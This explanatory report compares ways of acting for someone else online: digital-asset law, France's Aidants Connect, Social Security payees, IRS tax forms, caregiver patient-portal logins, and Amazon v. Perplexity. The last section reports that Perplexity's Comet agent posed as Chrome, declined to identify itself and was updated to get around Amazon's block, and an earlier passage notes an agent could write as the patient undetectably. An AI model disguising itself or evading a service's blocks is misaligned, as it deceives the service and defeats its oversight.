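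The first rule could surprise people. If the father used a site's tool years ago to give his ex-wife access and exclude everyone else, that choice would override a new power of attorney naming his daughter. The second rule helps owners, because a clear instruction in the document overrides a ban that the father accepted only by agreeing to the service's general terms.

Under the default rules, an attorney-in-fact with general authority can get a list of whom the owner exchanged email and other private messages with and when, along with other records such as stored photos. To read the messages, they need a power of attorney that expressly covers the contents. The original 2014 version of the rules protected messages less, and technology companies and privacy advocates strongly opposed it, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *RUFADAA vs. UFADAA*.

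The attorney-in-fact sends the service a written request, a copy of the power of attorney and a certification under penalty of perjury that it is still in force. The model law suggests giving the service 60 days to comply. The service can choose to provide full access to the account, enough access for the task, or only a copy of the records, and it can charge a reasonable fee. It can refuse a request for only "any email pertaining to financial matters" if sorting the messages would be too burdensome, and the attorney-in-fact may then have to go to court.

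The service can also refuse if it knows that someone has lawfully used the account since the request arrived. This makes sense when a stranger claims to represent an owner who is active and well, but it makes the procedure unreliable for an owner who still checks email and wants help with it.

The digital assets act forbids an attorney-in-fact to use their authority to impersonate the owner. Yet the Uniform Law Commission notes that a service may comply by letting the attorney-in-fact reset the owner's password and enter the account. The ban therefore seems to cover deceiving other people, for example by writing to the owner's friends in the owner's name, but not using the owner's login. The service would know who had asked for access, but its records might show everything done afterward as the owner's activity.

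An attorney-in-fact who stays within their duties counts as authorized under state computer-trespass laws. However, the Uniform Law Commission warns that federal courts may not treat this state-law permission as decisive in deciding whether someone broke federal computer-crime law by accessing another person's account.

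## Acting for someone else in government accounts

People who need help with their bank account often need help with government websites too, for example to claim a housing benefit or file a tax return. France built delegation into a login system that many of its agencies share, so one mandate can cover all of them. In the United States, each agency has its own procedure. A daughter whose father's bank accepts her power of attorney still can't use it to manage his Social Security payments, and the tax authority has its own forms.

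### How a French helper logs in for someone else

The French government runs a login service called FranceConnect. To use a government website, someone clicks the FranceConnect button and signs in with an account they already have, such as one from the tax office, the health insurance system or the post office. FranceConnect checks their details against a national register and passes their identity to the website. In its terms of use, FranceConnect (2026) tells people never to disclose their login name or password.

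That rule is awkward for people who can't manage a website and ask someone at a municipal social-services office to do it for them. Aidants Connect is a free public service that gives these professional helpers a login of their own. Aidants Connect's *Livret d’accueil édition aidant*, a welcome guide for new helpers, and a screen-by-screen tutorial from Aidants Connect describe the process:

1. The helper's organization obtains accreditation, and the helper takes a training course. The helper then receives a personal card, or an app on their phone, that generates one-time codes.
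2. The helper logs in to Aidants Connect with a work email address and a code, then clicks a link that arrives by email.
3. The helper and the account owner agree on what the helper may do and for how long. The helper ticks the matching boxes on the screen.
4. The owner signs the mandate by logging in with FranceConnect. The helper confirms it with another code and prints a copy for the owner.
5. To do the paperwork, the helper goes to the agency's website, clicks the FranceConnect button and chooses the option for professional helpers. The helper picks the owner's name and the type of procedure, and the website opens in the owner's account.
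6. The owner gets a notice each time someone connects through their FranceConnect account.

The owner uses a password only in step 4. According to ANCT, the French government agency behind the service, a helper can start a procedure one day and finish it on another without asking for the password again. One helper quoted in the guide said that a case now took 40 minutes instead of an hour and a half. That is one person's estimate, but it suggests that a busy office might adopt the system to save time, and not only for security.

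Because the mandate is attached to the login, a government website that already accepts FranceConnect doesn't have to build its own delegate feature. The agency may also learn less about the helper. In the tutorial, the website opens in the owner's name, and the last screen shows that name where users would normally see their own. If the agency's records also show only the owner's name, the helper is a delegate at the login service but impersonates the owner at the agency, much as a message sent with Microsoft's Send As permission shows the recipient only the executive's name.

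### What the mandate covers

The standard mandate, which Aidants Connect also publishes in English, divides paperwork into ten categories: citizenship papers, family, social affairs and health, work, housing, transport, money, justice, matters for foreign nationals, and leisure. Some of these are broad. "Money" includes taxes, mortgages, savings accounts and serious debt, so there is no box an owner can tick to allow help with only a tax return.

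The helper must ask the owner before doing anything outside the chosen categories, but how far the software enforces this is less clear. The helper selects the type of procedure at each login and, once the agency's website has opened, seems to have the same functions as the owner. The written mandate also lets the helper act outside the login system, by phone, on paper, by email and on websites that don't use FranceConnect, and only the helper's duties limit those actions.

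The English version of the mandate lasts one year. It ends earlier if the helper finishes the listed procedures, if either side cancels it, or if the owner authorizes someone outside the organization instead. The last rule protects the owner from having two sets of helpers on the same case, but it depends on the owner remembering to tell the first organization. When a mandate expires, the helper can renew it with the owner's agreement.

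The mandate is between the owner and the organization, even though the owner may meet only one person there. Any accredited helper who works there can use it, so the owner doesn't need a new mandate when the usual helper is on holiday. The drawback is that the owner has also authorized helpers they may never have met.

Each organization therefore needs someone to control who has access. Aidants Connect's *Livret d'accueil édition référent* (2025) assigns this job to a "référent", a staff member who keeps the list of accredited helpers, gives access only to professionals, and disables the account and recovers the card of anyone who leaves. If the référent forgets, a former employee who still has the card could presumably keep opening the accounts of everyone with a current mandate.

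### Notices, records and liability

The notice sent at each connection is the owner's main protection against that kind of misuse. None of the bank or email arrangements routinely gives the owner such a notice. A Gmail owner, for instance, gets no message when a delegate opens the inbox. An owner who receives a notice on a Sunday, when the help office is closed, has good reason to ask who was in the account.

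But the people who need this service are often the least likely to read email. If an owner has no email address, the helper may create one, and may also create the FranceConnect account, after telling the owner. The notices then go to an inbox that the owner might never open and whose password the helper might know.

Aidants Connect describes its records inconsistently. A leaflet says the service traces and stores all connections, but *Éléments juridiques* (2024), the service's legal guide for helpers, says the platform stores no data. The second statement may refer only to what the helper types into the agencies' websites. The guide also recommends keeping the printed mandate for at least six years after it expires, as evidence in case of a lawsuit.

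The mandate protects the helper as well as the owner. A helper who only sits beside the owner and tells them where to click doesn't need a mandate, although the guide recommends one as a precaution. Once the helper types the owner's login details, fills in part of a form or confirms the owner's answers, the helper is acting for the owner and needs a mandate. Without one, the helper could face a claim of identity theft and have to pay damages. Professionals bound by confidentiality also risk a year in prison and a fine of €15,000.

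Under a mandate, the owner is responsible for the accuracy of what they tell the helper. If an owner forgets to mention a part-time job and the helper files a benefits claim that leaves it out, the helper isn't responsible for the omission. If the helper mistypes a figure, they can contact the agency to fix it; French law gives people a right to correct honest errors. The helper is liable if they deliberately enter false information or go beyond the mandate.

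### Who can't use Aidants Connect

A daughter can't use Aidants Connect to help her father, because only trained professionals in accredited organizations can have an account. The restriction keeps the number of helpers small enough to train and supervise. It also excludes people like her, who do much of the helping, judging by the surveys of banking helpers. Her father would have to visit a help office instead, or break FranceConnect's rules by sharing his password with her.

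Aidants Connect's *La charte de l'aidant*, a short set of rules for helpers, also requires them to check that the owner isn't under "tutelle" or "curatelle", two forms of guardianship in France. Presumably this is because an owner under guardianship may not be able to sign a mandate alone and already has court-appointed help.

Owners who can't travel to the office can still take part if they can consent orally. The helper marks the mandate as remote and gives the owner the paper copy later. Some people can't use FranceConnect, including children under 15, people missing from the national register, and anyone who shares a full name, sex, and date and place of birth with another person in the register.

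An early trial of the service in 2020 involved 14 trained organizations, 42 helpers with active accounts and 130 mandates, according to Aidants Connect. These numbers are too old to show how many people the service reaches now.

### Why Social Security doesn't accept a power of attorney

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays US retirement and disability benefits and Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which goes to people with little money who are older, blind or disabled. Neither an attorney-in-fact nor someone who shares a bank account with the beneficiary has authority over any of these payments. The SSA instead appoints a representative payee, a person or organization that receives the money and spends it on the beneficiary's needs.

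The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, traces this policy to a Treasury Department regulation on cashing government checks. The regulation distinguishes a general power of attorney, which covers the owner's affairs broadly, from a special one. The special one has to describe the purpose of the payments, name the attorney-in-fact, and state that it doesn't transfer to anyone the right to receive the money.

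Treasury accepts a general power of attorney only for certain checks, which are still payable if the owner dies. Recurring benefits require a special one. In 2004, Treasury gave two reasons for this:

- An attorney-in-fact can abuse a general power of attorney more easily.
- A special power of attorney makes clear to everyone who relies on it that the right to the payments still belongs to the beneficiary. It also shows that the beneficiary meant to authorize someone to handle these payments in particular.

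The distinction between kinds of check makes sense because the government still owes a tax refund to a dead person's estate, but a monthly pension stops at death. An attorney-in-fact who kept cashing pension checks after the death would be taking money that the government no longer owed to anyone.

Treasury's reasoning supports a narrower power of attorney but doesn't explain why the SSA rejects powers of attorney altogether. The regulation would let an attorney-in-fact with a special power cash a benefit check. The Social Security Act is the stronger legal basis for the SSA's policy, because it generally prohibits transferring control of payments to anyone except the beneficiary or a payee the SSA has appointed.

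Another, more practical reason is that a power of attorney typically involves no finding about whether the person who signed it can manage money, as the Social Security Administration's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Representative Payees* notes. The SSA wants to decide that itself, because appointing a payee takes control away from the beneficiary, while signing a power of attorney doesn't.

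### How the SSA chooses and supervises payees

The SSA presumes that an adult can manage their own benefits unless it has information suggesting otherwise. It can then consider legal and medical evidence and what relatives or others have observed. Under its regulations, it generally tells the beneficiary its plan before appointing a payee, and the beneficiary can object.

A daughter who already has a power of attorney for her father must still apply to the Social Security Administration (SSA) to become his payee. She fills in a form, proves her identity and, in most cases, attends an interview in person. The SSA must also check whether she has been convicted of a felony or imprisoned for more than a year, and whether it has ever removed her as a payee for misusing money. Her power of attorney counts in her favor, as a sign that her father trusts her, but the SSA can choose someone else.

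A payee who manages her father's benefits has authority over those benefits only. She can't manage his private pension or wages, or sign legal documents for him other than Social Security ones. But she has more control over the benefits than most delegates would, because the whole payment comes to her. She has to spend it on his needs, such as food, housing and medical care, and save whatever is left. She can't mix it with her own money. Individual payees can't charge a fee, though they can reimburse themselves for costs such as a taxi to the doctor. Once her father's needs are met, he has a right to some spending money, even if she disapproves of what he buys.

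The SSA adds a firmer limit when it owes a blind or disabled child on SSI a large sum in back payments. It pays the money into a separate "dedicated account", which the payee can use only for certain costs, mostly related to the disability, such as therapy, special equipment or changes to the home. The SSA doesn't block other purchases in advance, but a payee who makes one has to repay the amount personally.

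Every payee must keep records of what they received, spent and saved, and show them to the SSA on request. Many must also file a report each year. Congress ended the annual report in 2018 for spouses, for parents who live with the beneficiary, and for legal guardians who live with a child beneficiary. As a result, the SSA routinely checks the accounts of a neighbor or a nonprofit but not those of a spouse. The SSA can still select payees for a closer review, in which it or a partner organization checks whether the beneficiary has any unmet needs and whether the payee can account for all the money.

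A payee who misuses benefits must repay them and, if convicted, may face a fine or prison. If the payee can't repay, the SSA replaces the money in some cases, such as when its own negligence contributed to the loss. The arrangement has no expiry date, but the SSA can replace the payee or reconsider whether the beneficiary needs one.

About 5.7 million payees managed $81.4 billion for 7.7 million beneficiaries in the 2024 fiscal year, or roughly $10,600 per beneficiary. Nearly all children who receive benefits have a payee, but only 1% of retired workers do. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2016 study of retirees aged 70 or older, in which 9% of those with dementia had a payee, as did 2% of those with milder impairment. About 63% of the two groups had signed a power of attorney for health care. The comparison is imperfect because that document doesn't cover money, but it suggests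 that many families with a cognitively impaired relative plan ahead for medical decisions and never apply to become payees.

The French and American systems help nearly opposite groups. Aidants Connect requires the account owner to be able to consent and excludes people under guardianship, while the SSA appoints a payee only for someone it considers unable to manage their benefits. A capable retiree in the US who finds the paperwork tiring can't choose to have a payee.

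### Two forms for tax helpers

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, separates permission to see someone's records from permission to represent them. Form 8821 lets a helper receive the owner's confidential tax information, but not argue the owner's case or agree to anything on the owner's behalf. Form 2848, a power of attorney for tax matters, lets a helper do all three.

On each form, the owner lists the type of tax, the relevant tax form and the years. An owner applying for a mortgage could let a broker see only income tax records for 2024 and 2025. The IRS doesn't accept a general entry such as "all years". Owners can include future years, but only up to three years after the end of the year the IRS receives the form, so a form that arrives in December 2026 can cover tax years through 2029.

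The forms differ in who can be the helper. An owner can name almost anyone on Form 8821, including a company. On Form 2848, the owner can name only individuals whom the IRS allows to represent taxpayers, including lawyers, accountants, IRS-licensed tax specialists, and close relatives such as a spouse, parent, child or sibling. The representative signs a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that they are eligible. A daughter can therefore represent her father without any training, whereas Aidants Connect would exclude her.

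Form 2848 never allows a representative to cash the owner's refund check or direct the refund into the representative's own account. Representatives need specific permission to bring in another representative or to sign a tax return for the owner, and the IRS allows them to sign only in limited circumstances, such as when illness prevents the owner from signing.

The IRS generally records both kinds of permission in a database called the Centralized Authorization File, where each helper has a number. When a helper phones about an owner's taxes, the IRS employee can look up what the owner has allowed and for which years. A bank teller looking at a paper power of attorney has no such database to check. Tax professionals can also request authorization online, which the owner approves by signing in to an IRS account.

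To revoke either form, the owner writes "REVOKE" across the top of the first page of a copy, signs and dates it again, and sends it to the IRS. A representative who wants to stop writes "WITHDRAW" instead. A new Form 2848 also cancels any earlier one for the same taxes and years unless the owner asks to keep it. This is the reverse of the default in the Uniform Power of Attorney Act. The IRS can use this safer rule because it keeps the list of authorizations itself. But a new Form 8821 doesn't cancel a Form 2848, so an owner who wants an accountant to stop representing them and only view their records has to revoke the Form 2848 separately.

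### Scope, expiry, notice and vetting compared

| | Aidants Connect | Representative payee | Form 8821 | Form 2848 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Chosen categories of paperwork | All Social Security and SSI payments | Seeing records for listed taxes and years | Representing the owner for listed taxes and years |
| Expiry | One year in the standard mandate | None | None, but covers only the listed years | None, but covers only the listed years |
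| Notice to the owner | At each connection | Before the appointment | The owner signs the form | The owner signs the form and still receives IRS letters |
| Vetting of the helper | Accredited organization and training | Identity, criminal record and usually an interview | Almost none | Professional status or family relationship |
| Who can end it | Owner or helper | SSA | Owner or helper | Owner or helper |

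Agencies vet helpers most strictly when the account owner is least able to supervise them. The SSA investigates payees because it has already decided that the beneficiary can't manage the money, let alone check how someone else manages it. The IRS hardly examines the person named on Form 8821. A capable owner has chosen this person, who can only view information. Aidants Connect is the exception. Its owners can consent, but its helpers still need accreditation and training, perhaps because one login gives access to so many agencies.

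A beneficiary learns that a payee has been appointed but gets no message when the payee spends the money, so the SSA has to rely on what the payee chooses to record. A FranceConnect notice doesn't depend on the helper's honesty, but it shows the owner only that someone connected, so the owner would have to ask what the helper did next.

### Where an AI agent would fit

FranceConnect's 2026 terms, Aidants Connect's rules for helpers and the SSA's guidance for payees don't mention AI agents, and the two IRS forms have no category for them. The existing rules would exclude AI agents from most of these roles anyway.

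In France, an account owner who gave an AI agent their password would break FranceConnect's rule against disclosing it. If the owner signed in and then let the agent work in the open browser window, the password would stay secret, but it is unclear whether the terms forbid this. A professional helper who gave an AI agent their Aidants Connect login would violate the charter, which prohibits sharing access.

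An AI agent couldn't become a representative payee, since a payee has to be a person or an organization. The company that runs the agent could in theory apply as an organization, but it would have little commercial reason to, because the SSA lets only government agencies and community-based nonprofits charge beneficiaries a fee.

Form 8821 is the most promising of the four. An owner could name the company that runs an AI agent and list one type of tax and two years. The company's software could then examine those records but couldn't file or agree to anything. Federal law would forbid the company to use the records for purposes the owner hadn't approved. The owner couldn't name the company on Form 2848, which requires an individual. An accountant named on that form might use an AI agent to draft a letter to the IRS, but the accountant would still be the representative and would have to answer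 for the letter.

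## Family caregivers and patient portals

The banking surveys found that many helpers shared passwords, but some may have had no better option. Hospitals provide better evidence on whether people use delegation when it is available. Many US hospitals offer caregivers a separate login to a patient's online records, and researchers have counted how many families use one.

### A separate login to the patient's record

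A patient portal is a website or app where patients can read test results and doctors' notes, book appointments, request prescription refills and message their clinicians. Proxy access, which some hospitals call shared access, lets a patient authorize a relative or friend to use the portal too. *Shared Access to Patient Portals for Older Adults* (Wolff, Dukhanin and colleagues, 2022) explains that the caregiver registers and receives their own username and password. The hospital can then tell whether a father or his daughter sent a message, and he can revoke her access without changing his password.

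Proxy access to a patient portal doesn't let a caregiver make medical decisions for the patient. Salmi, Peereboom and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Portals Fail to Collect Structured Information About Who Else is Involved*, distinguish it from the role of a medical proxy, who has legal authority to make decisions for a patient who can't.

The hospital usually decides what caregivers can see and applies the same rule to everyone. *An environmental scan of shared access to patient portals* looked at about 20 health systems and found only two that let patients give different helpers different privileges. A single rule can't suit every patient. One might want a neighbor to be able to request refills but not read notes about a past depression, while another with failing memory might want a daughter to read every note.

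### Calls to 102 hospitals

In 2020, Latulipe and colleagues published a study of what hospitals tell families who ask for portal access. According to UM Today's *Security and privacy risks with patient portal accounts in US hospitals* (2020), an interviewer phoned each hospital, posing as a daughter looking for a hospital for her elderly mother, who would soon be living nearby. She asked whether she could have an account to help manage her mother's health. The calls took place between May and December 2018, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *45% of hospitals support password sharing for caregivers*. They covered one independent hospital and one belonging to a larger health system in every state and Washington, D.C., 102 in total.

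Staff at 69 hospitals said they offered proxy accounts, staff at 26 said they didn't, and staff at the other seven didn't know. Physician's Weekly reports that only 28 of the 69 let families set up the account from home. Twenty required the patient to come in, and 21 required both the patient and the caregiver to come in.

The interviewer also asked staff at 94 hospitals about using the mother's password. Staff at 42 endorsed the idea, 29 discouraged it and 23 wouldn't commit themselves. The lack of an alternative explains some of the endorsements, since 19 came from the 25 hospitals without proxy accounts. The other 23 came from the 69 hospitals that had them.

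Only 13 of the 69 hospitals (19%) let patients limit the types of information a caregiver could see, according to a Reuters Health report in The Rheumatologist. Latulipe told Reuters that staff who recommended password sharing were probably telling people to violate the portal's terms, and that the practice also violated HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

The calls show what one employee said, which may not have been the hospital's policy, since some staff may not have known about a feature their hospital had. The calls also don't show what families did next. Salmi and colleagues cite a federal report on 2013 to 2017 that put the share of hospitals offering proxy access at 86%, well above the 68% in the phone study. The figures are also old, and more hospitals may offer proxy access now.

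### A year of publicity at three health systems

In *A Multisite Demonstration of Shared Access to Older Adults’ Patient Portals*, Gleason, DesRoches and colleagues (2025) tested whether publicity would get more families to register. They studied 16,005 patients aged 65 or over at three US health care organizations, in a geriatric medicine service, three primary care clinics and a geriatric cancer service. About 91% of the patients had activated a portal account, but only 10.3% had a registered caregiver.

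The campaign ran for 12 months, starting in July 2022 at two of the organizations and three months later at the third. According to *Users’ perspectives on a demonstration to increase shared access* (Dukhanin, Wolff and colleagues, 2025), clinics put up posters, offered brochures at check-in and added a paragraph about proxy access to patients’ after-visit summaries. Some clinics also mentioned proxy access in reminder calls or while showing patients to the examination room. Staff had instructions for registering caregivers and could help patients register them on the spot.

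Gleason and colleagues counted new registrations among patients who didn't already have a registered caregiver:

| Period | Patients without a registered caregiver | New registrations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months before | 14,758 | 110 | 0.7% |
| 12 months of publicity | 14,594 | 195 | 1.3% |
| 6 months after | 14,016 | 91 | 0.6% |

The middle figure looks higher only because that period was twice as long. Registrations averaged about 18 a month before the campaign, 16 during it and 15 afterward.

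Registered caregivers used their accounts somewhat more after the campaign. Their average number of logins rose from 5.9 to 6.8 a month, and they looked at more test results and doctors' notes. Over the two years, though, about a third of them never logged in.

At the end, the researchers sent a survey through the portal. Of the 91 caregivers who answered, 48 (52.7%) said they logged in with the patient's credentials, 31 (34.1%) used their own, and 12 (13.2%) said it varied. Among the 1,664 patients who answered, 43.3% had heard of proxy access, and about a third of those had registered a proxy.

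The study had no control group, so it can't show what would have happened without the campaign. New portal registrations by patients fell over the same period, so the publicity might have kept caregiver registrations from falling too. The survey had a response rate of only 15.1%, and 91 caregivers are too few for a precise estimate. Gleason and colleagues also don't know how many of the 16,005 patients had a caregiver who needed access, so the 10.3% doesn't show what share of families turned the feature down.

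Many people may also not have noticed the campaign. Only 6.8% of those surveyed remembered receiving written material about proxy access at the clinic, and 7.6% remembered talking to staff about it. The result is therefore better evidence that brochures and busy staff don't reach many people than that well-informed families reject proxy access. However, the researchers chose organizations strongly committed to involving families, and an ordinary clinic might do worse.

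### Counting messages instead of asking people

Studies of portal messages, which avoid the survey's low response rate, also find caregivers using the patient's login. Salmi and colleagues describe a study of 752,551 messages sent to one health system in a year. Only 0.7% came from a delegate's login. The researchers then read 3,000 messages picked at random. Someone other than the patient had clearly written 7.4% of them, and the writer's identity was uncertain in another 8.9%.

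The gap may be especially wide for people with dementia, who often need the most help. In *Identification of Patient Portal Messages Sent From Non–Proxy Account Care Partners*, Portz, Martin and colleagues (2024) used software to look for caregivers' names in the portal messages of 789 patients with dementia in Colorado. Caregivers had sent messages for 57% of the patients, but only 7% were from proxy accounts.

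*The 21st Century Cures Act and Multiuser Electronic Health Record Access* cites an estimate that parents or guardians may also use as many as 76% of adolescents' own accounts, while families had created proxy accounts in 0.3% to 10% of cases. Proxy access was also uncommon at a Swiss hospital, where 2.4% of registered patients aged 65 or over had it, according to *Patient Portal Registrations at a Swiss Tertiary Referral Hospital*.

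ASTP/ONC, the US government office for health information technology, reports that the share of people who had opened the portal of someone they cared for rose from 24% in 2020 to 51% in 2024. It calls this "proxy access", but it counts anyone who opened the other person's portal, whichever login they used. The increase shows that more caregivers use portals, but not necessarily that more have their own logins, since some of it may well be password sharing.

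### Why caregivers keep using the patient's login

The most obvious cause is that registration can be difficult. Liz Salmi, who has a brain tumor, tried to register her husband in the two weeks before her third brain operation. The hospital was two hours away and required a signature in ink. After hours of calls and emails, she gave up and set her portal to send its alerts to her husband's email address instead.

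Hospitals can make registration much easier than this. David Dorr, a physician and Salmi's coauthor on the article, helps both his mother and his aunt, whose hospitals buy their records software from the same company. His aunt gave him access online in a few clicks. His mother had to visit a clinic in person, and he still never managed to log in fully. Her hospital had left registration to individual clinics.

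But difficult registration can't be the whole explanation, because many patients and caregivers in the publicity study found it easy. Dukhanin and colleagues suggest that removing this barrier exposed a deeper one, the belief that the patient's login was "good enough" for what people needed. One caregiver said that using her husband's login meant "no additional account to keep track of". A patient said his wife was the only person he would give access to, so he told her his password.

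All-or-nothing access adds to the problem. A daughter who already uses her father's login gains little by registering for her own if both show the same records and functions. All-or-nothing access may also put off patients who would have shared only part of the record. One patient said she hadn't been sure she wanted her children to see everything.

For *Solutions for Increased Adoption of Patient Portal Shared Access* (2025), Scerpella, Salmi and colleagues interviewed 47 people, including patients, caregivers and hospital staff. The caregivers wanted a more convincing reason not to use the patient's login. They also suggested a system like Netflix's, with one main account, smaller accounts under it, and detailed controls over who can see what. The researchers concluded that registering for shared access has to be easier than sharing a password. They chose to make an instructional video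 because it fit their budget, but they didn't measure whether it increased registrations.

A hospital can also discourage password sharing directly. In Gleason and colleagues' study, the geriatric service had the most registered caregivers of any site. When someone else wrote from a patient's account, staff there replied with a warning that the hospital might deactivate the account. Nearly 25% of the service's patients had a registered caregiver, compared with 5% at the primary care clinics. The warning may have helped, but more of the geriatric patients had dementia and probably needed a caregiver anyway.

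Dukhanin and colleagues suggest a gentler alternative, giving the patient's emergency contact access by default and letting the patient opt out. More caregivers would have access, but hospitals might have to get around privacy rules, and patients don't always want their emergency contact to read their records.

### The harm that shared passwords do

When a caregiver writes from the patient's account, the clinician may not know who is asking the question or reading the answer. A doctor who thinks she is writing to an elderly man might describe his prognosis differently if she knew his daughter would read it first. The hospital also can't tell who filled in a questionnaire about the patient's symptoms or uploaded a legal document, such as end-of-life care instructions.

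Patients who share their portal password may reveal more than they meant to. A caregiver could find sensitive information such as substance abuse, reproductive decisions and past diagnoses of stigmatized illnesses, according to UM Today. Many people also reuse passwords, so the portal password might also work for the patient's bank account.

A proxy account makes clear who is writing and doesn't expose the patient's password. It protects the patient's secrets only if the hospital lets the patient limit what the caregiver sees, and most hospitals in the phone study didn't. Latulipe and colleagues recommended that proxy accounts show very little by default. A caregiver with a separate login can still take over. A physician told Dukhanin and colleagues about a patient whose sister used proxy access to send so many messages that the patient withdrew from the conversation.

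Some researchers have looked for ways to tell who is using a patient's account without relying on the login. *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use*, a study based on interviews with 10 patients, considers having the portal ask users who they are after each login. Caregivers could continue, but the portal would encourage the patient to set up a proxy account. This depends on caregivers answering honestly. *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access* instead used an AI model to classify messages from teenagers' accounts by whether a guardian had written them. Both the guardian and non-guardian classifications were right more than 95% of the time, though the messages came from a single site and a small number of patients.

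### Would people treat AI agents differently?

The portal studies suggest that account owners won't necessarily use a delegate feature just because a service offers and advertises it, since they can share a login that already works. Letting an AI agent use the owner's logged-in browser is an even easier alternative than sharing a password, because the owner doesn't have to register anyone or even tell anyone the password.

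The comparison is weaker in other respects. Much of the difficulty with proxy access came from paper forms and clinic visits, whereas an account owner can authorize an app through OAuth in a few clicks. Keeping track of a second account is a nuisance for a husband but not for software. An AI agent's developer could also build it to use a delegate feature wherever one exists, while each family has to make that choice for itself. And someone who shares his password with his wife may hesitate to give it to a technology company.

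*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 205 users about what data they would let an AI agent use or share in imagined situations. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) asked software practitioners how they respond when an AI agent requests permission to do something. Neither study compares giving an AI agent a separate identity with letting it use the owner's.

It is also unknown whether better limits would persuade more people to delegate. Gleason and colleagues publicized features the portals already had, so their results don't show what families would have done if a separate login had let the patient hide some records. An account owner might have more reason to set up delegate access for an AI agent if it offered a limit that a shared password can't, such as permission to book appointments but not to read notes.

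If account owners let AI agents use their logins, hospitals may find the agents harder to notice than relatives. Caregivers often reveal themselves by writing something like "John needs a refill". An AI agent writing for John could instead put "I need a refill", and the clinic couldn't tell from the login or the wording that John hadn't written it.

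## Amazon v. Perplexity and a service's power to refuse an AI agent

Hospitals decide whether to offer caregivers a login. When the helper is a company's software, a service may also ask a court to block it. Judges must then decide whether the account owner's permission is enough or the service must also agree.

### Facebook's letter to Power Ventures

Power Ventures ran a website where people could manage their accounts on several social networks together. For a promotion in 2008, it used Facebook members' accounts, with their consent, to collect data and send messages advertising its site. Facebook sent the company a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address, but Power continued. *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc* (2016), a commentary by the law firm Seyfarth, describes evidence of a concerted effort to get around Facebook's countermeasures.

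Facebook sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. The act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, and also lets victims sue. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for Facebook on this claim. According to the summary in Justia's *Facebook, Inc. v. Vachani* (2016), the court set out two rules:

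- A company can break the law by accessing a computer if it never had permission, or if someone has explicitly revoked that permission.
- Violating a website's terms of use isn't enough by itself.

The court accepted that Power could at first reasonably have taken the members' consent as permission to use Facebook's computers. Once Facebook's letter arrived, Power knew it no longer had permission, and the members couldn't restore it.

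The court compared Power to someone who wants to borrow a friend's jewelry from a safe deposit box. The friend agrees, but the bank bans the borrower because he arrives carrying a shotgun. He now needs permission from both the friend and the bank. The bank in this analogy has a good reason to refuse, but the court's rule didn't require Facebook to have one.

Techdirt's *Appeals Court* objected that people should be able to give a company access to their own data. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, complained that the court focused on whether Power knew it was unwelcome and never properly explained what "without authorization" means.

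Power Ventures (2017) asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision, using the example of an imaginary photo-storage service called PhotoBook. A customer wants to move thousands of family pictures elsewhere and hires a "digital mover" because she lacks the time or skill to do it herself. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, PhotoBook could keep the customer by turning the mover away. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2017.

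### Comet goes shopping

Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. If the user is signed in to Amazon, the Assistant can look for products and buy them from the user's account, which is impersonation in the terms used for email.

Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon, traced the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, partly because customers could have trouble returning what they had bought. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies agreed on terms.

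Amazon noticed Comet's AI agent in its store in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused. Amazon added a technical block, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around it. These details come from Amazon's account, which a lawyer wrote while preparing to sue.

Browsers normally send websites a line of text, called a user-agent string, that names the browser. Amazon complained that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. It wanted Perplexity to use a string that showed when its AI agent was active, and to respect whatever Amazon decided about the agent.

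Amazon described this as a request for transparency but acknowledged that the string would let it block the Assistant. Perplexity therefore had a strong reason not to comply. A developer has little to gain from having its AI agent identify itself to a service that is likely to block it.

Kaba's letter, dated October 31, gave Perplexity until the following Monday. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon sued on Tuesday, November 4. The suit relied on the CFAA and a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act.

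### An injunction that never took effect

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of the store during the case. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*. The ruling closely followed *Power Ventures*, since the users' consent couldn't make up for Amazon's refusal.

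Perplexity appealed, and on March 17 the Ninth Circuit stayed the injunction. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that the stays kept the injunction from taking effect.

At a hearing in June, the judges seemed unsure how to describe what the Assistant does. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker pointed out that Congress had passed the CFAA in 1986, without AI in mind. He also asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, which mattered because the CFAA punishes only intentional access.

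On August 4, the three judges unanimously ruled for Perplexity and canceled the injunction.

### Why the court held that the user "accessed" Amazon

Judge Chesney had focused on whether Amazon authorized the access. The Ninth Circuit first considered whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or part of one, so the Ninth Circuit had to determine who was entering Amazon's computers.

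Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reconstructs the steps the court relied on:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, and the browser on the user's computer loads the page.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for what to do next on the page.
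4. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, which communicates with Amazon.

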